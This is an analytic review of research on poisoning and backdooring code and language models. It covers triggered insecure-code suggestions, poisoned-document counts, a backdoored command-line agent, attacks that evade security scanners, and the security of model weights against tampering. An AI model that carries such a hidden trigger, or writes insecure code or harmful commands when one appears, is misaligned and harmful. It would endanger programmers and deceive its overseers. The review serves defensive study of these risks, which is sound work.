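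The general test also did not detect some local damage. Models trained on the added files became worse at suggesting *other* settings from the same two software libraries. The correct setting came first 29% of the time instead of 41% for the secure-connection library, and 50% instead of 60% for the encryption library. In the targeted encryption attack on GPT-2, the figure fell from 21% to zero. A programmer who used that library every day might have noticed a problem even though the model's overall score was normal.

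### The size of the addition

According to the preprint, the attack added about 350,000 lines of code on average, while an average repository in the data set had about 17,000:

350,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 21 average repositories

At that average, the 2,800 training repositories would hold about 48 million lines, so the attacker's share would be roughly 0.7%. The published version gives a smaller addition of about 180,000 lines for the basic set of 800 files. Only 1.5% of repositories had more lines or more files than that. But a few big projects contain much of the world's public code, so dropping every repository above 180,000 lines would have removed about 42% of the training corpus.

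An outsider in 2021 would have had to get a very large amount of code into a fairly selective training set. Developers often chose repositories by their number of GitHub stars. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000, but their own experiment used only the top 3,400, which must have required slightly more stars. The best-placed attacker was probably someone who already owned a popular project, though its other contributors would have had good reason to question the sudden addition of 20 ordinary projects' worth of code.

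Other corpora were much less selective. OpenAI started with 54 million repositories when it built Codex, so an attacker's repository hardly needed to be popular to be considered. But 350,000 lines would have been a tiny share of that collection, so the same files would have had much less influence. The data experiment used a small corpus that was hard for an outsider to enter, and assumed that the poisoned files would get in.

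The attacker who altered the weights had neither problem, but needed access to the model itself, which most people who can upload code to GitHub do not have.

### Later attacks on fine-tuning sets

The next group of studies used newer models and usually poisoned a fine-tuning set. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) used the smallest of these sets in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, with 823 short English descriptions, each paired with Python code that implements it. They tested CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two small models pretrained on code, and a third model they trained from scratch. To poison an example, they kept the description and replaced its safe code with an insecure equivalent.

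With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the training set, the two pretrained models wrote insecure code for 12–41% of the test descriptions, depending on the model and the type of weakness. The model without pretraining did so for 6–9%. None of the models had written insecure code in this test before the poisoning. The researchers read every output because automatic checkers cannot handle program fragments. Each type of weakness had only 33 or 34 test descriptions, so a single output changed the result by about three percentage points.

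The highest success rate was about 81%, with less than 6% of the training set poisoned, but that percentage understates the attacker's share of the relevant examples. Two of the three groups of weaknesses had 73 insecure examples each, and the test used 33 descriptions from each group. This leaves 40 for training, the most that Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned in any run. In the runs with the most poisoning, the attacker had apparently replaced every training example on the subject, leaving the model no safe ones to learn from. The publisher of a data set could do this, but a stranger who adds files to the web could not, because other people's safe code would still be there.

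In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a much larger training set and poisoned a smaller share of it. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open family of code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They compared three ways of writing the poisoned files, two of them meant to be harder to detect, and tested each with four types of weakness. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of the model's ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code.

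The version with 350 million weights gave such a suggestion for about 42% of prompts with undisguised files, 41% with the first disguise and 20% with the second. Before fine-tuning, it did so for 12.5% of prompts on one weakness, 2.5% on another and none on the other two. The rates for a model with 2.7 billion weights were lower, at 35%, 35% and 19%. On a general coding test, the poisoned small model did a little worse than a cleanly fine-tuned one after three passes through the data, while the poisoned larger model did a little better.

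The attack succeeded least often with a weakness that was rare in ordinary code. Aghakhani and colleagues found the insecure code for that weakness only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 and 87 times for the two weaknesses with the highest success rates. They suspect that CodeGen's earlier training data had a similar pattern. If so, the poisoned files partly reinforced insecure coding practices that the model had already learned from other people's code.

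More training did not strengthen the attack either. When the researchers extended training to ten passes for one weakness, the success rate with undisguised files fell from 72.5% after the second pass to 45%. An attacker who cannot choose when training stops therefore cannot count on the higher rate.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, used the same CodeGen model and the same proportion of poisoned files. Their backdoor attack, CodeBreaker, was designed to keep security scanners from flagging either the poisoned files or the model's insecure suggestions. In the main test, 18 to 25 of 40 prompts containing a trigger phrase produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten tries. Without the phrase, at most one prompt did. The rate per suggestion was lower, with 95 to 185 of the 400 suggestions for triggered prompts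 being insecure.

The researchers put the phrase into the prompts themselves. An outsider who has poisoned a training set would have to rely on programmers writing the phrase on their own, or find some other way to get it into their files. Yan and colleagues also tried ordinary lines of code as triggers, which are more likely to turn up naturally. These worked about as well, producing insecure code for 16 to 28 of 40 prompts, but between 3 and 16 of the 40 prompts without the trigger also produced insecure code. In the targeted data attack on GPT-2, the model similarly learned the insecure suggestion better than it learned when to withhold it.

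| Study | Model | Poisoned share | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues | CodeBERT and CodeT5+ | 20 examples (2.9%) | The one output is insecure | 12–41% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million weights | 160 of 80,000 files (0.2%) | At least one of ten suggestions is insecure | 20–42% |
| Yan and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million weights | 160 of 80,000 files (0.2%) | At least one of ten suggestions is insecure, with the trigger phrase present | 45–63% |

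The studies count success differently, so the results in the last column cannot be ranked against each other. All the studies count what a model suggested, which can do no harm unless a programmer accepts it.

These studies also showed that scanning the training files was not enough, because a scanner checks for forms of insecure code that its makers know about, and the same weakness can take other forms.

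### From a fine-tuning set to public code

All three teams cite the danger of public code as a motivation for their work. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that a developer fine-tunes a model on a large data set from untrusted sources such as GitHub, and that the attacker can alter some of it. Some models were fine-tuned on such data. Salesforce, for example, made the Python version of CodeGen by taking a model already trained on several programming languages and training it further on public Python code from GitHub. "Fine-tuning" in these papers can therefore mean a stage that is closer to pretraining than to post-training on small, carefully chosen data sets.

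The attacker's share is still far larger than an outsider could expect in a corpus drawn from the whole web. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3. An attacker who supplied 0.2% of that corpus would have contributed about three times as many documents as Wikipedia, and one who supplied 2.9%, the share in the smallest study, would have contributed more than 40 times as many.

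This objection is weaker if the *number* of poisoned files matters more than their share of the training set, and some evidence suggests it does. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the training set to 160,000, which halved the poison rate to 0.1%. The success rate fell from 42% to 36% for undisguised files and from 41% to 35% for the first disguise, and hardly changed for the second. For one weakness, they increased the training set to 240,000 files and again saw no significant difference. They suggest that large models can memorise rare examples, so adding clean data does little to reduce the effect of the poisoned files.

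This result makes it unsafe to dismiss an attack merely because it poisons a tiny percentage of the training files. But it covers only a threefold increase in the size of the training set, and a web-scale corpus is many thousands of times larger than 80,000 files. A fine-tuning experiment of this size cannot show whether 160 poisoned files would be enough in a commercial model's pretraining data.

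The order of training also matters. In these experiments, the researchers trained the model on the poisoned files last and tested it immediately afterwards. A commercial assistant usually learns from public code early on and then goes through post-training on other data. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted in their largest model, though a tendency to write insecure code might last longer or fade faster. Still, a success rate measured just after the poisoned stage is probably too high for a model that will go through much more training before release.

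Finally, the researchers skipped collection and filtering, so every poisoned file was certain to reach the model. The 160 files in the *TrojanPuzzle* experiments were also 16 near-copies of each of ten originals, and corpus builders such as BigCode routinely remove near-duplicates. Aghakhani and colleagues used the copies to make their three methods comparable and do not think a real attack would need them. Still, the experiments tested only the effect of having 160 poisoned files in the training set, which is a very different assumption from having 160 files on GitHub.

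The results apply much better to an attacker who supplies fine-tuning data than to one who only uploads code to the web. Cotroneo and colleagues note that people often fine-tune models on only about a thousand examples. If a company downloads a set of that size from a public site, its publisher can easily control 3% of the examples, or all of them. The publisher can also replace safe examples and does not need to get past a web crawler. For this attacker, the experiments are fairly realistic, apart from the age and size of the models. For the web uploader, they show what could happen if enough of the files survived collection and filtering and later training did not undo the effect.

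### Tests on newer models

By late 2026, programmers were using far more advanced models than GPT-2 and the small CodeGen models. More recent experiments suggest that newer designs can still learn insecure behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data. For their scanning study, Yan and colleagues recreated the earlier attacks on CodeLlama, QwenCoder and StarCoder models, most with about 7 billion weights and some larger. They used poison rates between 1% and 5%, which is five to 25 times the 0.2% in the CodeGen experiments. The higher rates suited their need for a varied collection of poisoned models to test a detector on, but they also make the experiments less representative of what an anonymous contributor could achieve.

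*Poison with Style* (2026) reports success rates for an attack on a model based on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. After fine-tuning on poisoned data aimed at one weakness, poor input checking, the model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, it did so for 5.8% of prompts, compared with 3.4% for the original model. The attack was less successful with a weakness in database queries, where the share of vulnerable code rose from 10.4% to 67.2%. The researchers think Qwen's training had made it more resistant to that attack.

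Schuster and colleagues gave both attackers similar files to use on GPT-2 and compared the results. None of the other experiments described here repeats that comparison. Yan and colleagues wrote that CodeBreaker would also work for an attacker who alters the weights, but they studied only data poisoning because they considered it harder and more serious. No one seems to have compared the two attackers side by side on a modern coding model.

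The nearest substitute is a study by Boisvert and colleagues, who tested both kinds of attacker on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were agents that browse websites and use business software, and the attacker wanted them to send confidential information to an outside server. Both attacks worked, and a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak information more than 80% of the time.

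The researchers set up the two attacks to answer different questions. They varied the share of poisoned examples for the training-data attacker. For the weight attacker, they started with a heavily poisoned base model and varied how much clean fine-tuning it received afterwards. In one of the two benchmarks, they also tested the data attack on 115 retail tasks but the altered base model on 25 airline tasks. A gap between those two success rates would therefore reflect the tasks and the later training as well as the attacker's access.

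## Experiments that poison pretraining and leave later training clean

Since 2024, researchers have pretrained language models on partly poisoned text and then checked whether the attack survived clean post-training. Most experiments on code models omit this step. These studies come closest to the conditions a real training-data attacker would face, although the researchers still put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus.

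### Four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from an early version of the Dolma corpus. In most runs, the attacker supplied 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, scattered at random. The researchers assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model's design or post-training. They then gave each model two rounds of clean post-training, one on examples of good answers and one on pairs of better and worse answers.

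The experiments tested four attacks separately. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be confidential), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model's answers favor one product over another or treat a false claim as true.

Three of the four attacks persisted through the later clean training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor extracted more text from the larger models than a hand-written extraction attack did from clean models. The planted preferences and false beliefs also persisted.

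The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. Its trigger still changed the output drastically, but often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn coherent harmful answers. Clean safety training may therefore be only part of the reason it failed. This matters for code because an attacker who wants insecure software needs the model to write a working program with a flaw in it, which is harder to learn than producing nonsense.

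Because gibberish was the strongest attack, the researchers used it to look for the lowest effective poison rate. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001% (about a million tokens) but not at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues consider 0.1% a practical amount for an attacker to poison, but they base this on the largest Wikipedia attack that Carlini and colleagues thought possible, which Carlini's team did not expect anyone to achieve. Zhang's team also trained on only about 5% of Dolma and describes its work as an approximation of industrial pretraining. Every model saw the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents always changed along with their share of the data, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

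### The same 250 documents in larger and larger corpora

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more data, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. If the attacker needs a fixed share, the attack gets harder as scale increases. If a fixed number is enough, a larger corpus makes the attack easier because there are more places to put the documents.

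Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using the 20-token rule to set the amount of data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each and repeated every run with three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training), for a total of 72 models.

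The backdoor was gibberish again. The researchers measured perplexity, which is a score for how hard a text is to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's share was tiny:

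250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the data for the largest model

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not dilute the attack.

Two effects may have cancelled out. Extra clean data could weaken a backdoor somewhat, while a larger model could need fewer examples to learn it. Souly and colleagues discuss this possibility. The runs on half and double the data are the best check, since they change the corpus without changing the model. The backdoor worked in those runs too, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

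The team found the same pattern with another behaviour, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They continued pretraining a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Pythia is an open research family unrelated to the older code-completion model of the same name. Whatever the rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

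It held for fine-tuning as well. When the researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack passed 80% success with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which *n* is the size of the set and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*b*

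The title uses "near-constant" because, under the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn against extending the formula to a corpus of trillions of tokens, because quite different formulas could fit the same results. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, also raised the number needed for 80% success, from 20 to 90.

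Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training. They did simulate it on the language-switching models, where clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and about 100 of them brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, which is nearly the opposite of what the attacker had taught it. A developer who did not know what an attacker had planted might not include examples that counter it so directly.

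The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a gibberish backdoor measured straight after pretraining. In an appendix, the researchers classify most backdoors in the literature, including gibberish, as a simple collapse of the model's output. They name two exceptions, one of which is inserting vulnerabilities into code. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

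### A backdoor in a command-line agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested a behaviour much closer to programmers' concerns. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they tried to make a coding agent issue a harmful command by poisoning only its pretraining data.

They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each model read 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1%. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training to become agents that turn requests into command-line instructions. They learned first from worked examples, about half of them terminal tasks, then from pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally by trial and error on terminal tasks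 that a program could mark. The team trained every poisoned model with three random seeds.

The attacker wanted the agent to issue one fixed harmful command whenever a trigger appeared in its input. One trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was text that occurs naturally in a particular victim's setting, so the victim would supply it themselves.

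Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the worked examples, 91.3% after the safety stage and 92.7% at the end. With the rare string, the rates at the same points were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. In most cases the rate was much lower before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the conversational format used in the tests, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

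Ordinary tests would not have revealed it either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. On terminal tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents gave exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. (Those scores also show how limited these agents were.)

The results depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues compared two styles, and the figures above are for the stronger one. With the weaker style, the attack's final success rate on the largest model was 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. An attacker contributing text to the web would have to guess which style to use.

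Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may come from the requests used to test them. The researchers tested the rare string alongside unrelated tasks and left out requests that might have produced the harmful command without any trigger. They tested the natural trigger in requests for setup work, where such a command would seem less out of place.

Clean models never produced the harmful command, but they were very unlikely to, because it contained a detail specific to the attacker. Prompting a poisoned model without the trigger is a more informative control. Hu and colleagues ran that control on the rare-string tasks and a standard set of terminal tasks, where the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs after post-training. They report no such test for the setup requests, so it is uncertain how far the 92.7% depended on the trigger.

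### One try and thirty-two tries

For the headline figures, the researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They searched the outputs for the command and did not need to run it. A language model checked a sample of the commands and judged that at least 93.7% would have worked.

Repeated tries can make a rare event look common. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then

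chance of at least one success in 32 tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

For *p* = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. The table gives both measures for the finished agents at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over the three seeds.

| Trigger | Weights | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Natural text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
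| Natural text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between seeds. With the natural trigger, the 32-try rate for the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the single-try rate for the largest model ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%.

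The successes were concentrated on certain prompts. In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked in 4.0% of single tries. If the tries had been independent, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did. On those prompts, the agent produced the command in about one of every five tries.

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker will accept any victim, but the last column better shows what happens when a programmer makes one request. Even there, the largest model produced the harmful command about half the time with the natural trigger, which would be a serious problem in any product. The choice of measure matters much more for the rare string, where the rate falls from roughly one prompt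 in ten to fewer than one output in fifty.

### Number, share and the behaviour to be learned

The success rate of roughly 92% and the poison rate of 0.0005%, which appear in the same sentence of the paper's abstract, belong to different triggers. On the largest model, the team tested the 0.0005% rate only with the rare string, in a single run, and the 32-try success rate was 1.4%.

The next table shows the rare-string results for different amounts of poison, with one run per row. In these runs, smaller models were trained on smaller corpora, roughly in proportion to their size.

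| Weights | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
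| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |

In the largest model, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the 32-try rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. After a further 20-fold cut, the rate was 1.4%, an increase the researchers attribute to chance. These rates represent 8 and 14 of the 1,000 test prompts. The backdoor at the lowest dose is very weak, but the 14 were probably not false alarms, because the same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger.

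The natural trigger did no better with small amounts of poison. Its success rate in the finished agents was 0.0% with 250 documents at all three model sizes, and with 2,500 documents at the two smaller sizes. The team did not test the largest model with any amount between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so the results don't show how quickly the 92.7% success rate would fall with less poison, which is what would matter most to a developer.

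These results seem to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough at any scale. The attacker in the agent study used 2,500 documents and succeeded in only 0.07% of single tries. Those documents were much shorter than the ones in the gibberish study, so document counts are a poor comparison, but the attacker also used slightly more text and a larger share of the corpus. The poison made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is about 500,000 tokens, or 200 per document. The gibberish study used 420,000 tokens, and a share of 0.00016% was enough to backdoor a model with 13 billion weights.

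The remaining differences are the implanted behaviour and the post-training. Post-training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived it at a poison rate of 0.001%. More likely, a model needs far fewer examples to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger than to learn to issue a particular command in the right situation. Hu and colleagues similarly describe the near-constant number as a finding about simpler attacks.

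Fine-tuning experiments fit this reading. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, as a model's publisher could. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share. Yet no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor. The number needed may stay nearly constant as the clean data grows and still be several times higher for one behaviour than for another.

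Single runs in the agent study are too noisy to confirm that its threshold stays constant. Three runs used 50,000 poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes, and their 32-try rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains that pattern. In the largest model, the rates for three seeds at the same poison rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Poisoning without a trigger may follow a different rule. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies and found that the effect shrank steadily as the poison's share of training tokens fell. In their smallest model, before fine-tuning, the planted passages moved the preference by 18.6 percentage points at 0.1% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 3.0 points at 0.001%. A plausible reason is that ordinary web pages also discuss those companies and counteract the poison, whereas no clean text counteracts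 it when the trigger is a string that appears nowhere else. Insecure code without a trigger would be more like the company preferences, because public code contains many examples from other programmers facing the same security choices.

### Two theories of poisoning

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 bear on the question of number and share, though neither settles it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much a model's general quality suffers as the poison rate ε rises. They measure the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

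Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In the experiments, the damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, with a fractional exponent *a*. This was unexpected because the paper proves that damage should normally grow with ε² if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate and the clean model is at its optimum. A fractional exponent requires some departure from that smoothness.

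The proposed explanation is that rare examples carry a lot of the information in the data. A learner has to limit the influence of extreme examples, but a stricter limit discards more information from rare clean examples as it reduces the poison's influence. The best limit depends on the poison rate, which produces a fractional exponent.

To work this out exactly, Halder and colleagues use a much simpler learner than a language model. It estimates a large number of separate quantities by linear regression, and each training example carries information about just one of them. A parameter *q* describes how common extreme examples are, with smaller values meaning more of them. The theory then has two regimes:

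- If each quantity has only a few clean examples, the damage grows as ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)).
- If each quantity has plenty of clean examples, the damage grows as ε^(2−2/*q*).

For *q* = 2, the exponent is ½ when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

When clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate the quantity it affects. Less poison affects fewer quantities, but nothing outweighs it in those it does affect. When clean data is plentiful, every quantity receives some poison, and the clean examples dilute it. A backdoor with a rare trigger looks like an extreme case of scarcity, since no clean document contains the trigger. This would help explain how the average damage to a model can fall with the poison rate while one planted behaviour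 stays intact, but it is an analogy that the theory does not derive.

The theory's predictions closely match simulations of its own simplified learner but fit language models more loosely. The team trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that taught them to produce gibberish or switch to French, using higher poison rates than the attack studies did. The exponent changed with model size and training length, so there was no single law to confirm. To connect the theory with these runs, the researchers approximate late training by a simpler process and assume that training lasts about as long as a fractional exponent requires. They checked another assumption, about the shape of the model's error surface, on one model with 168 million weights.

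They also warn that the law may not extend to very small poison rates, such as that of an attack with 250 documents. They say they did not measure whether any backdoor worked. Their theory is about how much poison degrades a model, and a successful backdoor hardly degrades it.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) model the success of a backdoor using a network with a single artificial neuron. They calculate the required trigger strength, or how far the trigger must shift the input, for a given poison rate π. As π falls, this strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the network's internal features are fixed in advance, but only as π^(−1/4) if the network learns its features from the data, as modern networks do.

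If the data set becomes 20 times larger while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poison rate falls to a twentieth, and the trigger must become about 4.5 times stronger in the first case but only 2.1 times stronger in the second. Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the near-constant number found in language models. The match is only partial, because a constant number would require no increase in strength. Their experiments also used artificial data and small images, and it is unclear what trigger strength would mean for text.

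### Larger models and tailored vulnerabilities

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with each increase in model size, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. Evidence from the other pretraining studies is mixed. Size made little difference in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size for only one of their four attacks, the one that repeated prompts. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for the company preferences they planted. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

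These trends need not conflict, since learning a command and absorbing a preference are different tasks. But the agent study's main experiment trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. The smaller models were thus trained for much longer relative to their size. In the additional runs, where the corpus grew roughly in line with the model, 50,000 documents did not produce a steady rise.

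The largest agent had 4 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that leading models are orders of magnitude larger. They lacked the resources to test whether the trend continues. Many developers also now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that emphasizes high-quality data, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

For code, the most important limit is that the agent only had to reproduce one fixed command. The researchers did not show that poisoned pretraining data can teach a model to adapt a command to the system it is working on, or to write vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase it edits. They call the possibility of tailored vulnerabilities particularly worrying and leave it to future work.

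Some insecure code is much simpler than that. The weak encryption setting in Schuster and colleagues' experiments was a few characters long and the same in every file, so a model could memorise it as easily as a command, and it might survive post-training in a similar way. But post-training data for a coding model contains many examples of programmers choosing the safe setting, whereas nothing in the agent's clean training contradicted the link between the trigger and the command. None of these pretraining studies tested an insecure setting of this kind.

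## Security records and assessments of who can change model weights

An attacker who alters weights needs write access to a copy of the model that other people use, but doesn't depend on a developer's crawlers and filters. The original developer may have this access, as may its employees, intruders in its systems, companies that train or host models for others, and people who publish modified copies.

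### Using, reading and writing

Someone who can *use* a model can send it requests, someone who can *read* its weights can copy them and run the copy without the developer's safeguards, and someone who can *write* to the weights can change what the model does for everyone who relies on the altered copy. A thief who copies a commercial model's weights has changed nothing for its customers. To harm them, the thief would have to put an altered version back or persuade people to adopt one. An engineer who chooses which checkpoint goes into service might be able to replace it even without permission to download it.

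In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the API key would not have let the contractors change them.

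### What carries over from research on theft

The best-known framework for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. The report considers only theft, copying and imitation, and sets aside *integrity*, the security term for keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes. It draws on interviews with 32 experts to identify 38 ways of getting closer to a developer's weights. It also defines five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

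Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that no equivalent of RAND's framework exists for tampering. RAND has since extended its framework to cover another kind of secret, the algorithmic insights behind a model, but not tampering.

Much of RAND's 2024 work is still useful against tampering. RAND did not assess tampering, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how each attack or safeguard works.

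| RAND's finding about theft | Does it apply to tampering? |
|---|---|
| Attackers can get in through stolen passwords, software flaws, suppliers, bribed staff or physical break-ins | Yes, but the intruder also needs permission to write |
| Insiders are a significant risk | Yes, and an insider who changes a file in place has nothing to smuggle out |
| Developers should keep weights on a limited number of monitored systems | Yes |
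| More than one person should authorise sensitive access | Yes, if the rule covers changes and releases as well as copying |
| Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice | No, because the attacker doesn't need to move the model out |
| An attacker can imitate a model by collecting its answers | No, because this gives no control over the original |
| Once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies | No, because users still need to know that nobody has altered theirs |

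RAND also scored how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method. Those scores measure progress towards stealing weights from an average technology company with basic security, so they do not estimate the chance of tampering.

Intruders have had write access at technology companies before. RAND lists Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cites a 2010 Wired article reporting that the hackers could alter source code.

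### Insiders and intruders at the developer

An insider needs permission to change a checkpoint, the program that trains it, or the choice of which checkpoint customers get. An intruder must take over an account or machine with that permission. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an altered version released by Anthropic could reach customers of all four companies.

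Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on its model weights. Two mainly hinder theft by limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems and blocking storage of weights outside the company's security perimeter. The other eight should also help against tampering. They include approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights, hardware keys for logging in, a list of the only programs that may run on staff devices, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. None of the ten checks that the weights in service match the ones the company approved. Anthropic may well have such a check, since the report lists only notable controls and withholds some details for safety reasons.

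Anthropic designed the protections to stop most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, along with unsophisticated insiders. It excludes from that goal both states that use novel attacks and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers many of the employees best placed to alter a model. RAND's third security level, by contrast, is supposed to withstand insiders as well as criminal groups.

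Anthropic kept the exclusions in its next report six months later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. According to the post, Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

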